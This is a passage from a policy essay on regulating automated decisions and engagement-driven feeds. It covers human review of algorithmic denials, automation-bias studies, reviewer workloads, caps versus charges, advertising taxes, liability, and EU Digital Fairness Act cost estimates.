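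About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). In the other 23 countries, a rider generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform yet, though he can rely on Article 22, as the Uber drivers did. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

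### Who may deny medical care

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, not just group data.

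An insurer can still let software approve requests, so the law blocks optimization only when it saves the insurer money at the patient's expense. This costs less than having doctors review every request. If software can safely approve 85 requests in 100, doctors need to read only the other 15.

Other American rules differ mainly in how much they let decisions rely on software's advice. Federal guidance for Medicare Advantage allows algorithms to assist, but the insurer must base its decision on the individual patient, and a suitable health professional must review any denial made on medical grounds. Since mid-2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A 2025 Texas law forbids automated systems to make a denial on medical grounds even "partly", which could rule out denials in which a doctor merely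 follows the software's recommendation.

None of these rules removes the insurer's financial interest in the doctor's decision. In January 2026, Medicare began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. Licensed clinicians have to make the denials, but they work for the same companies, which earn a share of the money saved when a request is refused.

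### Do people exercise judgment?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Because nobody read the images without advice, part of the drop may reflect the loss of useful help, not automation bias, but experience did not make the radiologists immune.

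Experiments with language models have found the same problem:

- Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. All of the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice had none.
- Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles, some with an AI assistant that was secretly right or wrong. In the first, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect.
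- Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates. Without AI advice, they chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the advice strongly favored one race, they followed it about 90% of the time.

These participants were not deciding real cases, and real consequences might have made them more careful. Their advisers were also wrong far more often than a good system would be. But a rare error could be harder to catch, because reviewers who have seen 200 sound recommendations have little reason to doubt the next one.

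Records from public offices show that staff sometimes accept software's decisions uncritically and sometimes usefully resist them. From 2014, Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon. Critics blamed the staff's heavy workloads and their fear of having to justify a change, though the low rate could also mean that the software was usually right.

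Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. When a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores, workers were less likely to follow those than the correct ones, even though they did not know about the fault (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). In a later study of the same office, Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The workers had spoken to the callers and could look up families' records, so they knew things the score left out.

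Overriding a score can also make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of those judges did no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it, so a law that gives every judge the same discretion allows both harmful and helpful overrides.

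*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Green argues that the policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty software and shift the blame for its errors to the clerk who approved them. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to present evidence that its proposed oversight works, then submit both to democratic review before deployment.

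The Allegheny results are an exception to Green's general conclusion, but they are consistent with his remedy. An agency with workers like Allegheny's could show that their oversight works, while the Polish job centers would have had difficulty doing so. His approach would delay the use of some useful software while agencies gathered evidence. That delay seems reasonable where an error deprives someone of an income or medical care.

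### Seventy-two seconds a case

If a platform's software flags 400 riders a day for dismissal and the platform employs one reviewer, she has 72 seconds for each case in an eight-hour day without breaks. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that, over two months, doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was a routine check of billing codes for low-cost tests.

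In 72 seconds, the reviewer can read the software's summary and click a button. Checking the evidence takes longer:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the flag and the main reasons for it | 1 |
| Compare the rider's route with traffic and restaurant delays | 4 |
| Read complaints and the rider's own account | 4 |
| Decide and write the reasons | 3 |

At 12 minutes each, a reviewer can handle 40 cases a day, so 400 cases need ten reviewers. If a reviewer costs €30 an hour, the cost of a review rises from 60 cents to €6. The platform could reduce the total cost by flagging only its 120 strongest cases, which would need three reviewers. The other 280 riders would keep their accounts.

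More time won't help a reviewer who has no authority to disagree. Suppose confirming a flag takes ten seconds, but overriding one requires a ten-minute report to a supervisor. Each override then takes the time allotted to more than eight cases, and a reviewer with a daily target will learn to avoid them. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2025), 2,784 people checked AI-generated data, and those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't.

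Managers can also make agreement with the software a target. The medical news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary told staff to keep patients' stays in nursing homes within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. If the algorithm predicted a total of 1,000 days for a group of patients, staff could depart from that total by only ten days. UnitedHealth said that the algorithm did not make coverage decisions.

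The Platform Work Directive deals with several of these problems. Article 10(2) requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions, to give those staff the training and authority to override the decisions, and to protect them from dismissal for doing so. Article 9 requires platforms to disclose the main factors in a decision and their relative importance. But Article 10(5), which reserves dismissal for a human being, doesn't specify how much time or skill that person must have. A national law could fix this by applying the requirements of Article 10(2) to whoever signs the dismissal.

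An inspector could test whether reviewers use their own judgment by giving them cases with deliberately wrong flags. If reviewers caught only 5 of 50 such cases, they would probably miss most genuine errors too. The test cases would have to be old or invented so that no rider loses an account because of the test. The platform could also have reviewers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's score. Comparing these decisions with the rest would show how much the score influences reviewers, which is the divergence from the baseline that the rule is supposed to limit.

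### Delay, inconsistency and bias

Human decisions take time, and delay can hurt the people the rule protects. A patient may need treatment before a doctor can read her file. Delay can also endanger others. Article 10(5) of the directive covers suspensions as well as dismissals, so if software detects at 3 a.m. that a stranger is driving on someone else's account, the platform needs a person on duty to block the account. An exception for short emergency suspensions would solve this, as long as the account reopened automatically if no one confirmed the suspension within hours.

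People are also inconsistent. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. And people's decisions can be worse on average than software's. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated from New York City bail records that an algorithm could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime. The estimate came from a simulation in which judges followed the algorithm, but real judges often depart from it.

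Defenders of human judgment reply that different people make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 riders work in a hilly district where deliveries take longer. A single program has a 10% chance of wrongly classifying them all as lazy and dismissing them. If twenty managers are responsible for 50 riders each, every manager independently has the same 10% chance of making this mistake. The expected number of unfair dismissals is 100 either way, but the chance that all 1,000 riders are dismissed is one in ten with the program and one in a hundred billion billion with the managers. A rider dismissed by one manager may also find work under another, which is impossible if every platform uses the same program.

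This argument is weaker when managers share a prejudice, as they often do. A fault in one program is also easier to correct once someone finds it, because a single update fixes every later decision, while twenty managers may each need persuading.

The argument also fails if all the managers see the same score. If they confirm 95% of a faulty program's flags, they still dismiss about 950 of the 1,000 riders. The participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues had no shared preference for one race until they received the same biased advice. If reviewers recorded their own decisions before seeing the score, more of their errors would stay independent, but the software would save less time.

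## How tight a limit should be and what it costs

Giving a reviewer 12 minutes per case instead of 72 seconds makes each decision cost ten times as much. Limits on feeds also require more staff, reduce revenue or remove recommendations that people would have liked, and a tighter limit usually makes these drawbacks worse. Governments seldom know in advance by how much. They can fix the limit and accept the drawbacks, or charge platforms for optimizing harder and let them decide how far to go.

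### A cap or a charge

The economist Martin Weitzman compared these two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). To apply his result to a feed, let q be the amount of restraint, such as the cut in daily minutes of use. B(q) is the benefit of that restraint in harm avoided, and C(q) is what the restraint costs. Then

advantage of a charge over a cap = (σ² / 2C″²)(B″ + C″)

- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit of restraint.
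- C″ is how fast the marginal cost rises as restraint increases. It is positive.
- B″ is how fast the marginal benefit changes as restraint increases. It is negative, because the first units of restraint prevent the worst harm.

Suppose C″ = 1 and the marginal cost is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower than the regulator thinks, so σ² = 4. Under a cap, platforms deliver the planned restraint either way. Under a charge, they add restraint only until another unit would cost more than the charge it saves, so they deliver two units less than planned when the marginal cost is higher and two more when it is lower.

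This flexibility saves 2 in costs on average, but it also makes the amount of harm less predictable. If B″ = −3, this variation reduces the expected benefit by 6, so the charge does 4 worse than the cap. If B″ = −0.5, it reduces the expected benefit by only 1, so the charge does 1 better. A cap therefore works better than a charge when harm rises steeply past some level, but worse when harm rises gently.

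The formula leaves out the regulator's error about the harm because that error affects both approaches equally if it is unrelated to the error about costs. With engagement, the two errors are probably related, because the posts that hold people longest are the most expensive for a platform to give up, and some of them may also do the most damage. Robert Stavins showed in 1996 that this kind of link favors caps. The covariance of the two errors, divided by C″, must be subtracted from the formula, so in the second example a covariance above 1 would make the cap the better choice.

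### Which harms rise steeply

Lost sleep is a good candidate for a cap, since half an hour of videos does a teenager much more harm at midnight before school than at five in the afternoon. Repetition may be another, if the fifth dieting video in a row does more harm than the first four together. A delivery deadline becomes dangerous at about the point where a rider can meet it only by running red lights. The harm from regretted time seems to rise more steadily, because the fortieth wasted minute is about as bad as the sixtieth.

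These are guesses about the shape of each curve. The Canadian trial of a one-hour limit on social media tested no other limit, so it cannot show whether 90 minutes would have worked as well.

Harm can also rise gradually across a population even when it rises steeply for each person. Suppose each user is harmed only above a personal threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 30 and 180 minutes a day. Total harm then rises smoothly, with no obvious place for a cap. A 60-minute cap would be tighter than necessary for 80% of users and too loose for the other 20%. This strengthens the case for a charge, or for letting people set their own limits.

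### Taxes on advertising

No country seems to charge platforms for minutes of use, but several governments tax advertising revenue. Austria introduced a 5% tax on large companies' online advertising in 2020. Maryland's tax, the first of its kind in the United States, has applied since 2022 at rates from 2.5% to 10%, depending on a company's worldwide revenue. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, partly to push platforms towards subscriptions.

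Suppose a platform earns one cent a minute from advertising, and a user would spend 70 minutes a day on a calm feed and 110 on an infuriating one.

| Rule | Daily earnings, calm feed | Daily earnings, infuriating feed |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 70 cents | 110 cents |
| 10% tax on advertising revenue | 63 cents | 99 cents |
| 50% tax on advertising revenue | 35 cents | 55 cents |
| 1.5 cents for each minute beyond 60 | 55 cents | 35 cents |

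A tax on revenue takes the same share of both feeds' earnings, so the infuriating feed still earns more at any rate below 100%. The charge on long use leaves the other feed earning more. It works much like a one-hour cap, except that a platform can pay to go past the hour when the extra minutes are worth a lot. Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in 1976 that a well-designed mixture of caps and charges can do at least as well as either alone.

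A revenue tax weakens optimization where raising engagement costs money. If a new ranking model costs $40 million and brings in $50 million, a 50% revenue tax leaves the platform only $25 million of that income, so it won't build the model. A heavy tax on advertising revenue can also lead a platform to change its business model. One that could earn $100 a year per user from advertising or $60 from subscriptions would switch to subscriptions under a 50% tax, but not under Maryland's. Subscription services still want people to keep coming back, but they earn nothing directly from an extra hour of viewing.

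Platforms can also pass the tax on to advertisers. Google responded to Austria's tax by adding a 5% fee to advertisements shown there, so Austrian shops that advertised paid much of it. Maryland tried to stop companies from listing its tax separately on customers' bills, but a federal appeals court struck down that provision in 2025 on free-speech grounds.

### Liability and the Los Angeles verdict

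Courts can make platforms pay for harm after it happens. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent for designing social media platforms that harm young people, according to Vagnoni's report on the Italian bill. The jury awarded $6 million to the plaintiff, a young woman who said she had become addicted to the companies' services as a child (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)), so a higher court may still change the result.

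Meta alone took in $6 million about every 20 minutes in 2024, so this award on its own gives the company little reason to redesign anything. The verdict matters because thousands of other people have brought similar claims. If 3,000 of them went to trial and a third won $6 million each, the total would be $6 billion.

In theory, liability works very well because it charges platforms for harm rather than for minutes or revenue. Each platform can look for the cheapest way to cause less harm, and regulators don't have to know where the harm begins. But much of the harm never reaches a court, because it is too small to sue over or too hard to trace to one app. Suppose a feature earns a platform $1 billion a year and causes $2 billion of harm, but only a tenth of that harm leads to an award. The platform expects to pay $200 million, so it keeps the feature.

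A verdict against a design also comes years after the design was introduced, and it doesn't specify a design that would have been acceptable. Legislators could combine the two approaches by giving platforms that stay under a cap some protection from lawsuits. This would give platforms more reason to comply, but it would be a mistake if the cap turned out to be too loose.

It also matters what platforms are liable for. *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (Withrow and Weissmann, 2025), a paper for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, discusses California's SB 771, which would have let people sue when a platform's algorithm delivered content that violated state civil rights laws. Free-speech groups warned that platforms would remove large amounts of lawful speech to protect themselves, and the governor vetoed the bill in October 2025.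 The Los Angeles case, by contrast, was about addictive design, which a company can change without deleting anyone's posts.

### Who pays

| Who pays | Main costs | Rules that cost them most |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Recommendations they would have liked, age checks, time spent on settings | Bans on personalized feeds |
| Creators and small sellers | Fewer chances to reach strangers, dearer advertising | Bans on personalization, advertising taxes |
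| Platforms | Lost advertising, redesign, records for inspectors, fines | Time ceilings, caps on ranking strength |
| Regulators | Technical staff, data, lawsuits | Caps on ranking strength |

Some of these costs are transfers, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. If a time ceiling costs a platform €100 million in advertising and advertisers move €70 million of that to newspapers and other websites, the net loss of advertising revenue is €30 million. Taxes and fines are also transfers, because the government receives what the platform pays.

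The drop in purchases at Alibaba suggests that small sellers would bear a real loss if they could no longer find customers. A critic claimed in Euronews (2025) that personalized advertising brings EU businesses at least €100 billion in additional sales and supports about 600,000 jobs, and feared that the Digital Fairness Act would in effect prohibit such advertising. The Commission's proposal, published a year later, is much narrower. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 bans advertising based on profiling only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the advertising uses sensitive data such as health records. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban on advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it.

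Users could also lose privacy. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) presents the objections of CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies. CCIA Europe objects that the act's wider definition of vulnerable consumers, which includes people with an addiction or in financial distress, could force services to monitor behavior to identify them. Under the act's articles on personalized advertising and pricing, traders need not process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable, which partly answers this objection. CCIA Europe also warns that the ban on repeated prompts could cover reminders to turn on two-step login or review privacy settings. A short exception for security messages would prevent this.

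Regulators' costs depend on how much they have to inspect. The Commission took two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding on TikTok's rabbit holes. The DSA lets the Commission recover its costs from the largest platforms through a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income, so taxpayers don't have to pay for all of it.

### The €13.7 billion estimate

The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, as Domínguez de Olazábal reports. That total covers all the proposed measures, including those on subscriptions, game currencies and influencers, so only part of it can come from limits on addictive features. The total also includes the value of lost time.

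The European Commission had earlier estimated the financial harm from problems online at €7.9 billion a year or more, a figure that left out lost time and harm to mental health. Even if the act prevented all €7.9 billion, another €5.8 billion would have to come from time saved or from a different way of counting. At €10 an hour, €5.8 billion equals 580 million hours, or about 77 minutes a year (13 seconds a day) for each of the EU's 450 million consumers.

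A modest effect on people's time would justify the estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on what an hour is worth. If everyone used their phones one minute less a day, the benefit at €10 an hour would be about €27 billion, twice the official total. If people enjoyed most of that minute, the benefit would be far smaller.

The Commission's 2024 evaluation of existing consumer law found that compliance cost businesses much less than the harm cost consumers (European Office of Cyprus' *Commission evaluation shows the benefits and limitations of online consumer protection laws*). The Commission put the compliance cost at no more than €737 million a year. The new act would have to cost almost 19 times as much to exceed €13.7 billion in benefits. But the €737 million figure is for the old rules, and the new ones require companies to redesign their interfaces.

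Forecasts of compliance costs also have a poor record. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, concludes that the Commission significantly underestimated the cost of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, especially for small and medium-sized firms. ICLE (2026), an American law and economics center that is skeptical of EU digital rules, adds that legislators often add last-minute provisions after the impact assessment is finished. Parliament and the member states have yet to amend the Digital Fairness Act, so its final cost could differ from any current estimate.

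### Easing off alone

Suppose two rival platforms each decide how hard to optimize for engagement. The table gives the yearly profit of the platform making the choice, in millions of euros.

| | Rival pushes hard | Rival eases off |
|---|---|---|
| **Push hard** | 40 | 60 |
| **Ease off** | 25 | 45 |

Each side earns more by pushing hard, whatever its rival does, so both push hard and earn 40 each. If both eased off, they would earn 45 each. A rule that applies to both removes the penalty for easing off first, as a minimum delivery time does for food platforms.

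If real platforms were in exactly this position, they would have a reason to ask for such a rule. CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, is opposed, which suggests that the platforms expect to earn less if everyone eases off, though they may also distrust the people who would write the rule. In that case a rule can still be worthwhile for users, but it has to be compulsory. Albert, Sax and Helberger, who argue for an ambitious Digital Fairness Act, say that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If so, one well-meaning platform can do little about them.

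A common rule can also help large companies, because much of the compliance cost is the same for companies of any size. If new records and audits cost €2 million a year, a platform with 100 million users pays two cents per user and one with 200,000 users pays €10. *Digital Fairness Without Red Tape*, a briefing from the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, makes this objection to the act. *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, points out that the act would cover any business that uses commercial practices to influence consumers online.

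The GDPR provides some evidence for this concern. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors in the week after the law took effect. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers.

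If small services are exempt, a teenager whose main app stops after an hour can move to a small app that the law doesn't cover and that may have weaker safeguards. Evidence on how much people switch is mixed. In the 2020 election study, people with chronological feeds spent 7.8 more hours on TikTok and YouTube over three months, or about five minutes a day. But when Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks, the users gained about an hour a day and also spent less time on other social media. Perhaps people look for a livelier feed when theirs becomes duller, but lose some of the habit when they leave a site altogether.

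Users have also left platforms over content rules. Withrow and Weissmann note that strict moderation during the pandemic created a market for Truth Social and Rumble, and that later changes at Twitter sent many people to Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads. It is unclear whether as many users would leave over a slightly weaker ranking, which most might not notice.

### The case against mandates

Withrow and Weissmann oppose most laws on ranking algorithms, partly because they regard them as laws on speech. Their first practical argument is that personalization is useful. Without it, they say, Spotify could not suggest new artists and a hiking app could not recommend nearby trails. They criticize a 2021 Senate bill, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which would have required even small services to offer a feed that used no data about the user except what she had explicitly supplied for that purpose.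 The usefulness of personalization is a good argument against removing it everywhere, but a limit on how strongly a system optimizes can keep most of it. A music app that chose at random from a listener's 50 best matches would still suggest artists she is likely to enjoy.

They also doubt that algorithms cause much of the harm people blame on them. They cite the finding that people moved to a chronological feed in 2020 became more likely to click on partisan news, and other research that attributes polarization more to television and political leaders. The first finding counts against chronological feeds as a remedy, but it doesn't show that ranking at full strength is harmless. In the X experiment, published after their paper, switching ranking on changed political attitudes. Polarization is also only one of the harms at issue, and a platform that doesn't affect people's politics could still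 disrupt their sleep.

Their point about errors is harder to answer, because a platform that classifies 99.9% of its 350 million daily uploads correctly still makes 350,000 mistakes a day. A filter for neo-Nazi material may remove a documentary, and one for self-harm may remove a support group's video. Any limit that depends on a video's subject, such as a cap on repeated dieting videos, will make similar mistakes, although delaying a support group's video does less damage than deleting it. A random draw among high-scoring posts, or a ban on notifications at night, doesn't require classifying content.

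Withrow and Weissmann would rather rely on competition and on "middleware", software that lets users add their own ranking or filters to a platform such as Bluesky. Middleware is promising because one person can choose a less optimized ranking without imposing it on others. But competition rewards platforms for how much people use them, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people often use social media more than they want to. A platform that helped them cut back would lose advertising to one that didn't. People also stay where their friends are, which makes it hard to switch platforms.

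On transparency, they warn that lawmakers could use compulsory audits to threaten platforms over lawful speech. They are more open to giving independent researchers controlled access, provided that a law protects users' data and settles who is liable for leaks. That openness is compatible with setting limits later, because researchers with such access could run the experiments needed to set a sensible cap.

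### Loosening a strict cap or tightening a loose one

Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve gives a reason to start low. If x is the distance from the baseline as a multiple of the distance at which true value peaks, then

share of the best possible gain = x(2 − x)

Stopping at half the best distance keeps 75% of the best possible gain, while going to three times the best distance causes a net loss three times as large as that gain. Suppose the best distance is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the best possible gain is the same in both cases. Stopping at the midpoint, 2, yields 44% of that gain on average. Stopping at 1.2 yields 80%, the highest average possible. Feeds may not follow this curve, but the limit should still be below the midpoint on any curve where the losses from going too far grow much larger than the losses from stopping short.

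A regulator can also change the cap as evidence arrives. Suppose harm begins above either 60 or 120 minutes a day and nobody knows which. One regulator sets the cap at 30 minutes and raises it by 30 each year until harm appears, then lowers it by 30. Another starts at 150 and lowers the cap by 30 each year until the harm stops. The table shows the total of the yearly gaps between each regulator's cap and the true threshold, in minutes.

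| True threshold | Strict start: total too strict | Strict start: total too loose | Loose start: total too strict | Loose start: total too loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 | 30 | 0 | 180 |
| 120 minutes | 180 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If the two thresholds are equally likely, the strict start is better whenever allowing a minute too many does more than 1.4 times as much damage as allowing a minute too few. The loose start is better for harms that are mild and easy to reverse. Both calculations assume that a year is long enough to detect harm. If detection takes three years, the loose start exposes people to much more harm, and a regulator who starts strict may loosen the cap several times before the damage from the first loosening shows.

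A regulator that holds everyone to a strict cap of 30 minutes also learns nothing about the effects of allowing 60. To find out, it would have to give some randomly chosen adults a looser limit and compare them with the rest. Without such a test, a strict cap could last for decades, because officials get blamed for visible harm but seldom for enjoyment that people never had.

Whether the first cap is strict or loose also affects a platform's incentive to study safety, which matters because platforms hold most of the data. A platform under a strict cap earns more if it can show that a looser one is safe, so it has a reason to run the study, but also a reason to design it to favor that result. If the cap starts loose, the platform profits from delay and has little reason to look for harm. A law could have a loose cap expire on a set date and a stricter one replace it, unless independent researchers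 using the platform's data find that the loose cap is safe.
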